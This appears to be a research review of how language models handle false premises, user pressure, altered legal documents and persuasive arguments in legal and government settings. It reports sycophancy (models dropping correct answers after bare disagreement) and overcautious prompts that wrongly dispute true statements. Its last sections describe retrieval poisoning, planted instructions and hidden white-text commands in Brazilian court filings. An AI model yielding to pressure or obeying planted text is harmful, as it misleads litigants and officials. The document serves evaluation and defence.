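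*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of cancer patients' questions, suggests that a model can know a fact and still not use it to correct the person asking. When physicians rated answers to real questions, GPT-4-Turbo scored highest, at 4.13 out of 5. Yet it fully corrected only 15% of the false premises in a separate set of questions. Lack of knowledge may still explain some failures, because a model can't correct an error about a rule it has never learned.

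### AdversaRiskQA

In January 2026, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues published *AdversaRiskQA*, a set of 400 questions on health, finance and law. Each one opens with "As we know" and a false statement, such as that a city can never be liable when neglected roads injure someone, and then asks about a related subject. The team chose this opening because earlier work had found that confident statements misled small models more often than tentative ones with phrases such as "I think".

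To write the 100 law questions, the researchers used GPT-5 to extract facts from accepted answers on Law Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site, and turn each fact into a false version. They then reviewed the results by hand. Half of the questions are basic and concern general principles, such as the rule that a valid contract requires offer, acceptance and consideration. That rule is true only in some countries, since many civil-law systems do not require consideration. The other half are advanced and require more specialised knowledge, for example that US courts generally don't admit statements made during settlement negotiations.

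An LLM, GPT-5-mini, graded each reply on whether a reader would learn from it that the opening statement was false. Its grades matched those of human reviewers on 90–95% of a sample. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed.

| Model | Health, basic | Health, advanced | Finance, basic | Finance, advanced | Law, basic | Law, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 48 | 92 | 76 | 60 | 76 |
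| Qwen3-30B | 82 | 55 | 94 | 78 | 78 | 82 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 77 | 65 | 80 | 76 | 74 | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85 | 65 | 96 | 54 | 56 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79 | 68 | 92 | 64 | 58 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 87 | 96 | 82 | 94 | 92 |
| Average | 79.5 | 64.7 | 91.7 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 76.0 |

Law had the lowest average on basic questions and the highest on advanced ones. Szelestey and colleagues suggest that this is because advanced questions give more context, or because popular legal myths have contaminated the training data. Such myths would make basic questions harder because they are mostly about basic law. But nobody independently checked which questions were difficult, and with 50 questions at each level, GPT-5's two-point gap in law is a difference of one question.

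Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-OSS-120B has six times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B, but it averaged 71.5% across the six columns, against 71.0% for the smaller model. Among the Qwen models, the mid-sized one did best.

The paper's abstract ranks a different model first, Qwen3-Next-80B, with 94.7%. This figure leaves out every question on which any of the six models gave an unusable reply, such as an empty one or a copy of the prompt. That removed 175 of the 400 questions, including 40 of the 100 on law. Qwen3-Next-80B gave 94 unusable replies, the most of any model, and GPT-5 gave none, so excluding these questions helped the model that failed most often. Many of the failures in law involved police powers, arrest or detention, and the researchers suspect that safety filters caused them. The figures that include every question are the better guide, because an empty reply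 also fails someone asking about their rights after an arrest.

Both sets of figures also partly measure whether models volunteer corrections, which matters less than whether a false premise leads them to a wrong answer. In many of the questions, the false statement has little to do with what the user wants to know. One prompt, for example, claimed that police need no reason to demand a person's identification, then asked who authorises search warrants. Five of the six models failed on it. A model that replied only "a judge" would have failed despite answering correctly. The instructions limited every model's answers to the essential information, which made this more likely. No model failed on the statement about neglected roads, which was followed by a question about when someone can sue a public works department over them. Any direct answer to that question contradicts the false statement.

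In a separate experiment on the second of these, the researchers had Qwen3-30B answer the questions with and without the false statements, split its answers into individual claims, and checked each claim with a web search. Overall, the false statements made no significant difference to the average number of correct claims per answer, which was 7.70 with them and 7.65 without. In law, the average rose from 6.42 without them to 7.39 with them, mostly because the answers to basic questions became longer. The share of claims that were correct stayed at about 88%.

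This is mildly reassuring, at least for one model, about whether one falsehood leads to others. But counting correct facts misses the kind of error in the Child Benefit example. When a prompt said that the human body has 106 bones (it has 206) and asked which is the longest, the model described the femur and scored seven correct facts out of seven, even though it did not point out that the number was wrong.

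### When the cases support no argument

An instruction can also rest on a false premise. For example, a lawyer who tells a model to argue from two precedents assumes that they are relevant. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (2025), Zhang, Gray and colleagues tested how models respond when the precedents are irrelevant.

The test used US trade secret law, where researchers have long described cases as lists of standard factors. For instance, "agreed not to disclose" favours the plaintiff, and "information could be reverse-engineered" favours the defendant. Each model received a current case and two precedents in this form and had to write the plaintiff's argument from one precedent, the defendant's reply from the other, and the plaintiff's rebuttal. If the cases had no factors in common, the model was instructed to say so in a set phrase and stop.

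In 30 of the sets, the current case shared no factors with either precedent. GPT-4o declined to argue in 26 of the 30, Qwen-QWQ-32B in 17, Llama 4 Maverick in 15, and a DeepSeek model in seven. Llama 3 70B declined once, and the other three models never did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the task was easier than real legal work, because the prompt stated the rule for stopping and the factors were numbered, so a model only had to compare three lists.

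Outright invention was less common. When an argument was possible, the factors that a model made up or attributed to the wrong case numbered less than 10% of those supplied. Omission was a bigger problem. In the standard task, GPT-4o-mini mentioned only 42% of the available factors and GPT-4o mentioned 85%.

When no argument was possible, the rate of invention rose to 15% for the weakest model, Llama 3 8B. With about 36 factors in each set of cases, that is around five false attributions per argument. One of the examples from Zhang and colleagues contradicts their statement that the arguments produced in these sets did not misattribute facts. The DeepSeek model's reasoning included a note to stop if there were no common factors, but its argument then wrongly listed two factors as present in both the current case and a precedent. Because the factors and the precedent were real, a judge would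 have to compare the argument with the original cases to discover that the analogy was false.

The cases were synthetic. Another language model extracted the factors from each argument, so some of the counts may be wrong. The study also reports rates of declining only for the sets where declining was right, so it can't show whether GPT-4o was good at recognising an impossible task or just more willing to decline.

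### Disputing true statements

A developer can make a model challenge more false premises by telling it to be suspicious, but it may then challenge true ones. In the Child Benefit example, an overcautious system might wrongly tell a parent that the three-month limit on back payments is also a myth. Lawyers have another reason to dislike such a system, because they often ask a model to assume something untrue for the sake of argument. Dahl and colleagues suggest that the right balance may differ between lawyers and people representing themselves.

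The clearest measurement of both errors comes from medicine. Zhu and colleagues built *Cancer-Myth* by having language models write patients' questions around common myths about cancer and keeping those on which a model failed to correct the myth. Physicians then checked the questions, leaving 585. GPT-5 did best, fully correcting the false premise in 42% of them. The rate would probably be higher for ordinary patients' questions, because a model had already failed on every question in this set. For comparison, *Cancer-Myth* also includes 150 questions that physicians confirmed had no false premises.

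The researchers then used an automated method to find a more cautious prompt, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the false premises from 41% to 88%. But its score on the sound questions fell from 96% to 68%, because it wrongly flagged about a third of them as containing a false premise. It also did worse on five standard medical tests. Adding an agent to watch for false premises had an even larger side effect in a system of several cooperating models, which then misjudged 65% of the sound questions.

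Whether the cautious prompt is worth using depends on how common false premises are. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 questions to a chatbot contain one. At Gemini's original rates, it would correct about 20 of the 50 and wrongly dispute 38 of the other 950. With the cautious prompt, it would correct 44 and wrongly dispute 304, so about 24 more people would be corrected and 266 more would be told that something true is false. An agency would need to know how often its own users are mistaken before choosing such a prompt.

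A model that answers every question never wrongly disputes one, so a low rate of wrongly disputed questions isn't impressive by itself. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small model that Apple provides to app developers. It refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, but it also gave confident answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. Pandey and colleagues reduced such confident errors from 75% to 3% by asking each question several times and withholding the answer when the replies disagreed. This method takes more computing time and leaves more questions unanswered. It would also miss a legal myth that the model repeats every time.

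None of the legal studies above measures both errors on matched questions. Dahl and colleagues came close, because they also asked when the Supreme Court overruled each of 279 decisions that it really had overruled. But they accepted only the exact year, so their error rate combines wrong years with denials that the overruling happened.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a test that would show whether a model corrects a false premise without also disputing a true one. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks, "Do I have 30 days to appeal?" The usual period is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. A model that says yes and cites the 30-day rule is citing a real rule that does not apply, and someone who relies on that answer on day 40 could give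 up an appeal that is still open. If the opponent is a private company, 30 days is correct, and a model that disputes it fails the test.

Taranukhin and Shwartz's scoring also limits the credit for a reply that refuses everything when a narrower answer would have been safe. So far, they have tried it only on 18 replies they wrote themselves, to check that the labels work, so they have no error rates for real systems.

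## Disagreement, claimed authority and persuasion

A user can also mislead a model after it has answered. Suppose the model correctly says that the deadline to appeal in the case against the Department of Veterans Affairs is 60 days, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. It's 30." The user gives no legal reason, so the model should keep its answer. Switching to 30 would be sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer to agree with the user or a claimed authority.

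Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* recounts a case of apparent sycophancy outside the laboratory. A woman settled a disability dispute with the insurer Nippon. A year later, her lawyer refused to reopen the settlement because she had signed a release. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered yes, and she fired her lawyers. One conversation can't show that her wording caused the answer, because nobody knows how ChatGPT would have replied to a neutral question about the same letter.

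### How the tests work

*PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) pairs each neutral multiple-choice question with a copy that ends in a false expert claim, such as an experienced physician's assurance that option B is correct. A fixed rule determines the wrong option in advance, and the model's settings stay the same, so the added claim is the only difference between the two runs.

They sort the results into eight outcomes instead of counting only right and wrong answers. For example, a model that was right at first may keep its answer, adopt the expert's wrong option or switch to a different wrong option. Adopting the expert's option suggests deference, while switching to a different wrong option suggests that the model was unsure to begin with. A model that was wrong at first may also correct itself.

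In a multi-turn test, the pressure comes later in the same conversation:

1. The tester asks a neutral question and notes whether the answer is correct.
2. The tester objects without giving any legal ground, for instance by simply disagreeing or by claiming to be a lawyer.
3. The tester records the model's new answer and objects again.
4. At the end, the tester counts how many of the initially correct answers survived every objection.

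Scoring the replies is difficult because a model may back away from its answer without adopting the user's. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the LLM grader records which answer the model committed to in its first reply and in a later one, rather than judging whether a reply is sycophantic. The researchers then calculate rates from those records.

### How failures accumulate

The effect of repeated objections compounds, as it does with repeated rewordings. If each objection independently leaves a correct answer unchanged 90% of the time, about 59% of the initially correct answers (0.9⁵) remain after five objections.

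Independence between objections is an assumption that may not hold. Answers that survive four objections may be the ones the model learned best, which would make them more likely to survive a fifth. But repeated disagreement may also have a cumulative effect, making the fifth objection more likely to change an answer than the first.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results in *SPINE* that can be used to check the assumption. They had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The 100 questions were about general knowledge, not law, and each contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A tested model failed if it asserted the false belief as a general truth. The expected figures in the table assume that each later objection has the same effect as the average of the first four.

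| Model | Correct at first | Left after 4 objections | Left after 9 (expected) | Left after 9 (actual) | Left after 24 (expected) | Left after 24 (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98 | 75 | 54 | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 58 | 30 | 38 | 4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 | 50 | 23 | 24 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 49 | 22 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Gemini lost correct answers much faster than it would have if each objection had acted independently. It had kept about as many as DeepSeek after four objections, but after nine it had 7 left and DeepSeek had 24. Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra kept theirs for longer than expected, probably because objections were very unlikely to change some of their answers. Testers therefore can't calculate the result of a longer conversation from the first few objections.

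Results also depend on the choice of adversary. When Tang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with fixed scripts from an earlier test, DeepSeek's failure rate by the fifth turn fell from 50% to 20%. The model's position weakened most often under emotional appeals, on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic. The appeals may not have been the cause, because the simulated user chose its tactics as the conversation went on and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening.

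DeepSeek's written reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of its failures on these questions. More legal training data would do little to prevent such failures, because the model already has the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the replies, including its own, which may have favoured it. A human who checked 100 turns agreed with its verdicts on 88.

### Why a model that resisted lawyers still failed

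*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* shows how a test that applies only one kind of pressure can mislead a buyer. Its 180 questions, mainly on US law, include bar-exam-style questions, contract clauses, invented scenarios and items from LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. The pressure is rhetorical and never includes a legal reason to change the answer.

A three-phase protocol measures the accuracy of each model's first answers, its Legal Sycophancy Index and its sequential survival rate. The index is a combined score that gives extra weight to pressure from claimed authority, and a lower score means a safer model. The survival rate is the share of items on which the model withstands a series of challenges.

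The second phase produced 6,305 valid interactions, in which the models abandoned 62.1% of their initially correct answers. On questions with four options, they adopted the tester's planted wrong answer 49.6% of the time.

One model had the second-lowest index, so an ordinary robustness evaluation would have ranked it second-safest. Under sequential pressure, it kept its correct answer on fewer than 7% of items, the second-worst result. It changed most of its correct answers after ordinary disagreement, before the simulated user claimed any professional credentials.

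If 37.9% of correct answers survive each challenge, the average here, about 5% would survive three independent challenges, so a survival rate that low is not strange in itself. The concern for a buyer is that the index did not predict it. First-answer accuracy did not predict it either, since it ranged only from 60.0% to 68.9% while the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.78.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model keeps 95% of its correct answers when the user claims to be a lawyer, 90% when the user claims to be a judge, and 30% when the user just disagrees. If the score gives each authority claim a weight of 40% and plain disagreement 20%, the model gets a fairly high 80%, even though any user can make it abandon most of its correct answers by disagreeing once. If the three challenges are made in sequence and act independently, only 26% of the correct answers survive all of them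 (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30).

Models also differ in which kind of pressure most easily changes their answers. The model that best resisted users claiming to be attorneys changed its answer on 70.7% of items when users simply disagreed. Testing only authority claims makes sense if the concern is pressure from lawyers, but members of the public are more likely to ask "Are you sure?" than to claim authority.

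The most effective type of pressure can also change during a conversation. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied five models that handle both images and text. Claimed authority was more effective than social pressure in a single turn, but social pressure was more effective when the pressure was repeated.

Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. If a model scored 65% on a four-option test by answering 53% of the questions from knowledge and guessing at random on the rest, about 18% of its correct answers would be guesses. This could explain part of a 62% loss, but not most of it.

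### Manipulated legal documents

Lawyers and judges often give a model documents to work from, and these can also introduce a false authority. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues at the University of Bologna call excessive trust in a misleading reference "citation sycophancy".

The study's main legal test, LEGAL-LINK-EU, is a set of 1,127 multiple-choice questions on European Union law. The questions come from 880 pairs of documents dated between 1953 and 2025. The EU's official database links the documents in each pair through one of seven relationships. For example, one act may repeal another, correct it, extend its validity or make it obsolete. The model being tested must work out the legal effect of the link, such as whether an older rule still applies. A Google model wrote the questions, using instructions that the researchers had refined with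 the help of an LLM grader.

The study compares law with medicine along four axes:

- Knowledge recall is accuracy without any documents.
- Knowledge grounding is accuracy with reliable reference material.
- Knowledge confidence is accuracy when someone has altered that material to suggest a wrong answer.
- Format perturbation covers changes to the layout of the question, such as removing the correct option and offering "none of the provided options" instead.

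The researchers manipulated the legal documents in four ways. They changed effective dates, altered a rule's territory or exceptions, changed which provision depends on or outranks another, or added background that encourages a wrong reading. The altered text never stated the wrong answer, and the instructions allowed models to disregard material that seemed misleading. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on LEGAL-LINK-EU and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

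| Model | Law, no documents | Law, genuine | Law, altered | Medicine, no documents | Medicine, reliable | Medicine, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
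| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

When given altered legal documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the documents were steering them towards particular wrong answers. GPT-OSS 20B got 53.9% right from memory and 13.7% with altered documents, which means the documents changed at least 40% of all its answers from right to wrong. Altering a fifth of the material reduced its accuracy to 36%.

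The models could handle changes in the law over time as long as the documents were genuine. Gemini correctly answered 98.8% of the questions on implicit repeal, in which a later act displaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it. With altered documents, its score was 4.7%.

Some of this deference is reasonable. If someone changes the date in a copy of a regulation, a careful lawyer who reads only that copy will probably get the date wrong too. A lawyer could catch the error by checking the official source, but the models in this test had no way to do that.

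Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine, but their results only partly support this. The two GPT-OSS models were far less vulnerable in medicine, but the other five fell to between 11% and 19% there, and four of those did worse than in law. Reliable references also helped much more in law, partly because of the study's design. The researchers wrote the legal questions from the documents and required that nobody could answer them without those documents, whereas they took the medical questions from an existing exam and used a language model to generate the accompanying passages.

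They also argue that larger models are more sycophantic, partly on the basis of a Citation Sycophancy Index. If *G* is accuracy with genuine documents and *M* is accuracy with manipulated ones, the index is

1 − (*G* − *M*) / (1 − *M*),

which simplifies to (1 − *G*) / (1 − *M*), the error rate with genuine documents divided by the error rate with manipulated ones. A higher value is supposed to mean more resistance. Llama-3.1 8B scores 47% and GPT-OSS 120B scores 9%, but much of that gap exists because Llama made four times as many errors with genuine documents. The index rewards a model for failing to use good sources. Within families, the evidence that size matters is thin, because accuracy with altered documents rose slightly from the smaller Qwen to the larger one and was almost the same for the two GPT-OSS models.

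High scores on legal exams may partly reflect skill at spotting which option looks like an answer. In the format tests, the researchers deleted the question text from a set of standard legal exam questions and left only the four options, and Gemini still picked the right answer 65% of the time. When they replaced the correct option with "none of the provided options is correct", its accuracy fell from 87% to 52%.

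### Models that decide between two sides

A decision-maker in a dispute between two parties is supposed to respond to argument. Changing an answer, which has counted as failure so far, can therefore be appropriate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) starts from the principle that each party has a right to a hearing. A hearing means little if a party's arguments cannot affect the outcome, so a fair judge has to be open to persuasion. But a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate is unfair to a party with a good case and a poor lawyer.

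To find out how models handle this tension, the researchers took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Such cases have no undisputed right answer, so instead of accuracy they measured whether the result depended on which model had written the arguments. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups then made about 24,000 decisions in all, each time reading one argument per side from two different advocates.

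Since chance determined which side an advocate argued, each advocate should win half the time if the quality of the argument makes no difference. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability for a pair of advocates as

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 times out of 100, *p* is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25, which is how far its win rate is from one half.

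Every set-up was persuadable to some degree. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which model decided. It won about 70% of the time with GPT-5.1 deciding and about 90% with DeepSeek's chat model. A party who could afford the better advocate would have had a large advantage with DeepSeek's model deciding, whatever the merits of the case.

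A low persuadability score is not necessarily a good sign, since a coin toss would score zero. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score in the study, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides' arguments. When they gave it only an argument for the side it had originally decided against, it switched 82% of the time. It looked independent in two-sided cases mainly because it was bad at telling which argument was stronger.

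Swapping the order of the arguments changed every model's result in at least 11% of trials. Suttle and Lillis attribute most of this to the order itself, because the models were fairly consistent when they decided the same case repeatedly without arguments. This conclusion goes too far for the models that the swap affected least. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92% of the time in one setting, so two runs can disagree up to about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08) without a swap, which is more than the 11% that changed after one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the swap changed the result in 18% of trials, and ordinary instability can explain a change in at most 6% of trials.

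The way an argument is presented to a model can matter as much as its content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when it read the facts afresh with an argument for the other side, and in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its first decision. Kim and Khashabi, in *Challenging the Evaluator*, also found that models endorse a counterargument more readily when it comes as a user's follow-up than when they compare both arguments at once. A court that wants a model's view of a dispute should therefore present both sides together and not argue with the first answer. GPT-5.1, however, changed its decision slightly less often when the argument came as a reply.

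It is harder to tell whether the models were responding to the legal content of an argument or to how well it was written. In eight further contests, an advocate model argued against a copy of itself, and only one copy had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight, with win rates between 51% and 68%. This suggests that legal content had some effect, though a small one.

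Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Like the deciding models, both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive advocate. The models also consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely better than chance, so their ratings are a weak benchmark for the models' judgments.

### Telling responsiveness from weakness

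Tests need to include both objections that should change a model's answer and objections that should not, just as they do with changes to the facts of a case. If every objection were wrong, a model that never changed its answer would get the best score.

In the appeal example, a user who claims to be an attorney and insists on 30 days gives the model no reason to change its answer, but a user who explains that the opponent was really a private company does. The tester should report both the share of correct answers that the model keeps after empty objections and the share of answers that it changes correctly after sound ones.

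*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tests general-purpose assistants for both resistance to pressure and selective updating, and finds that a model's willingness to change its answer does not show that it changes for good reasons. *Resistant to Lawyers* applies only unsupported pressure, so it can't show whether its steadiest models would also reject a valid correction. Molfetta and colleagues come closer to testing this, since they give models both genuine and manipulated documents.

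Even a two-sided test can miss sycophancy if the model never changes its answer. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of multi-turn legal consultations, found that models may adopt the client's version of events from the start and then use real legal knowledge to support it. The advice looks professional, and the model has no correct first answer to abandon. *DLawBench* uses a view of the case from the court record to check whether the model tested the client's account or only argued for it.

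Disputed cases are the hardest to test, because nobody can say in advance which answer is right. One option is to examine the model's reasoning. Chang's *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* describes a checker that does this without access to the correct answers. It checks whether the model's conclusion follows from its derivation, whether it is consistent, and whether the user's hints dominated it. That would catch a model that derives 60 days and then answers 30, but not one that reasons consistently from a rule that doesn't exist.

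A tester could also vary the style and substance of the arguments separately. The model would first get the same legal points in plain and in eloquent prose, which should not affect the outcome. The tester would then add a relevant precedent to the plain version, which sometimes should. Suttle and Lillis did not separate the two this cleanly, and they say they cannot quantify how much each contributed.

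Even with such a test, someone would have to decide how much influence an advocate should have. Suttle and Lillis call this a political question that depends on what people expect of the justice system and how it should treat those who argue their case badly. They propose comparing the models with senior lawyers and judges, who can also be swayed by good advocacy. Without that comparison, a 70% win rate for the better advocate shows that GPT-5.1 is persuadable, but not whether it is more persuadable than the judges it might assist.

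## False documents and hidden instructions in the material a system reads

In Suttle and Lillis's experiments, the advocates argued openly and the model read both sides. A party can also influence a model through the documents the model reads, in ways that neither the user nor the opponent can see. Altered EU documents and wrongly retrieved statutes misled models in the tests described earlier, but the researchers gave the models those documents directly. A real attacker first has to get a document into the system, so testers also need to examine how the system collects, reads and selects its material.

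### Where an outsider can interfere

An outsider can interfere with a retrieval system at several points between the collection of documents and the answer:

1. The operator chooses sources and copies their documents into a database. Anyone who can edit one of those sources can add text to the database.
2. Software extracts the text from each file. It picks up text that a human reader can't see, such as white type on a white page. If the page is a scanned image, the software has to recognise the letters, and a doctored image can mislead it.
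3. The search ranks passages by how well they match the user's question. An attacker who can predict the question can write a passage that ranks highly.
4. The model receives the chosen passages in the same prompt as the operator's instructions. When it writes its answer, it may treat a sentence in a passage as another instruction.

A court tool that summarises a filing puts the litigant's document straight into the prompt, so the document doesn't have to outrank others in a search. GOV.UK Chat is harder to attack with planted text because it searches government pages, which outsiders can't normally edit.

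An attacker can plant either false content, which is poisoning, or commands, which is prompt injection. In the earlier example of the pensioner's heating payment, a poisoner might plant a page that gives the income threshold as £45,000 instead of £35,000. The model would repeat the false figure while answering from the documents, as its developers intended. Someone using prompt injection would instead plant a command to tell every pensioner to keep the money. The rest of the page could be accurate, and the attack would work only if the model followed the command.

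To stop poisoning, the operator has to know where a document came from and whether its contents are true. Stopping prompt injection instead requires the system to treat everything in a document as material to analyse, never as instructions. Prompt injection also affects testing, since an LLM grader reads text that someone else wrote.

### Poisoning tests on general questions

The main poisoning experiments used questions about general knowledge or health, not law or government services, so their figures don't directly apply to any court or agency.

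Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and seven defences. They assumed an attacker who can add text to the document collection but can't change the user's question or see inside the language model. Some attacks are designed to produce a particular wrong answer, and others to make the system refuse to answer, either on chosen questions or whenever a certain phrase appears. A refusal attack on a benefits chatbot could stop people from getting any answer about one benefit.

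The researchers ran the attacks on five standard question sets and then on expanded versions with more passages containing the correct answers. The table shows how often six of the attacks produced the response the attacker wanted on two of the sets. These percentages are shares of all the targeted questions, unlike the attack success rate defined earlier.

| Attack | Aim | Natural Questions | Expanded | HotpotQA | Expanded |
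|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | Wrong answer | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| Prompt injection (white-box) | Wrong answer | 97% | 14% | 100% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | Wrong answer | 89% | 14% | 100% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Wrong answer | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |
| Jamming by planted instruction | Refusal | 85% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal on a trigger phrase | 99% | 5% | 100% | 1% |

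The extra passages helped partly by pushing planted passages out of the search results and partly by outweighing the planted ones that remained. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AS fell to 14% and 10% on these two expanded sets, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as still effective on the expanded sets. A related method, CorruptRAG-AK, still succeeded about half the time.

Purpose-built defences helped less than the extra passages did. Methods that try to detect planted text had a negligible effect on most attacks, and the best defences, which combined several techniques, gave only partial protection.

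An agency's collection probably resembles both kinds of question set, depending on the topic. Dozens of government pages may mention the main rate of income tax, so a false page would have to compete with all of them. The rule for an obscure licence may appear on only one page, so a planted document would have little competition. An average success rate across all topics would hide this difference.

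A University of Waterloo thesis, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, also found that good sources help protect against adversarial ones. Its first study gave six models health questions along with documents that experts had labelled as helpful or harmful. The models' answers were almost all correct with helpful documents, but accuracy could fall to nearly zero with adversarial documents written from scratch. Adding one helpful document to an otherwise adversarial set substantially improved the results.

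In the second study, five models had to verify claims about COVID-19 and rumours in the news. The models often reversed their verdicts when the documents took the opposite side, and the order of the documents affected the result. In both studies, documents written as attacks did more damage than existing harmful material. A test that uses only misleading pages found on the web may therefore underestimate what a deliberate attacker could do.

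These results support including an authoritative source in whatever the search returns. But in law, adding more sources is not always safer. Just after a new regulation replaces an old rule, the search may return one correct page and many outdated ones. At least one defence relies on a majority vote among the retrieved passages, which could then make a system less accurate on legal questions by favouring the old rule.

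### A defence proposed for government services

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a defence designed for government. Each document carries a digital signature that shows who issued it, and the system rejects documents without a valid one. Because a dishonest employee could sign a false document, the system also compares each new document with the authoritative ones it already holds. It flags the new document if it differs from them on the same topic or if no other document supports it.

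Patil tested this on 500 Wikipedia passages, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions, rather than on a government service. With no defence, the attacks succeeded on 8% to 13% of the questions, depending on the type of attack. None succeeded against the full system, which flagged no harmless documents.

The result is weaker than it looks. The percentages are shares of all 200 questions, including harmless ones that no planted document targeted. For forged signatures, 8% is only 16 successful attacks. A defence that blocks all 16 could still fail against up to about 19% of such attacks, at the 95% confidence level. Patil's upper limit is 1.9% because he counts all 200 questions. The comparison with existing defences also shows little, because he simulated the rival methods himself and one of them let through at most 0.5%. Even without the signatures, the document comparison blocked every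 attack, so the experiment doesn't measure what signatures add.

The system checked only new documents, so it missed changes an insider made to single numbers in documents it already held. These attacks succeeded on 17.5% of the questions. Patil suggests recording a digital fingerprint of every document at launch, so that any later edit shows up.

A harder problem for a government service is that a genuine change in the law also contradicts the existing documents. Patil expects a real change to appear in several places at once, such as a regulation and the guidance on it, but this can't be tested with Wikipedia passages. One of his own examples gives $943 as the correct monthly rate of Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, and $993 as the poisoned figure. But $943 was the rate for 2024. By the time the paper appeared in April 2026, the rate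 was $994, so the poisoned figure was more accurate.

Patil also writes that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, documented 89 retrieval-based services for citizens across 28 agencies. The report he cites, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), contains no such count. It covers 12 agencies, 11 of which reported a total of 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 the year before. About 15% of these, or roughly 42, were classed as government services, a category that includes projects such as document translation. More than half of the 282 uses were still planned or in development. Poisoning may threaten a large number of public services, but the report doesn't show how many.

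### Hidden commands in Brazilian court filings

Real cases of prompt injection reached the courts in 2026. On 12 May, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, penalised two lawyers for a command hidden in white text in an employment claim. The judge treated the command as an offence against the dignity of justice, and the lawyers jointly owed 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250. Galileu, an AI tool used in Brazil's labour courts, had flagged the petition, according to a court announcement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). An article published by OAB-MT, a state branch of Brazil's bar association, calls the judgment the country's first public precedent for punishing this practice.

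It isn't clear that the court's own system was the target. The OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* lists the case as an attempt to manipulate Galileu. But according to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), the command told AI tools to prepare a superficial defence and not to challenge the supporting documents. The employer's lawyers would normally write the defence, so the command may have been meant for their AI tool. The employer never answered the claim, so there was no defence to weaken.

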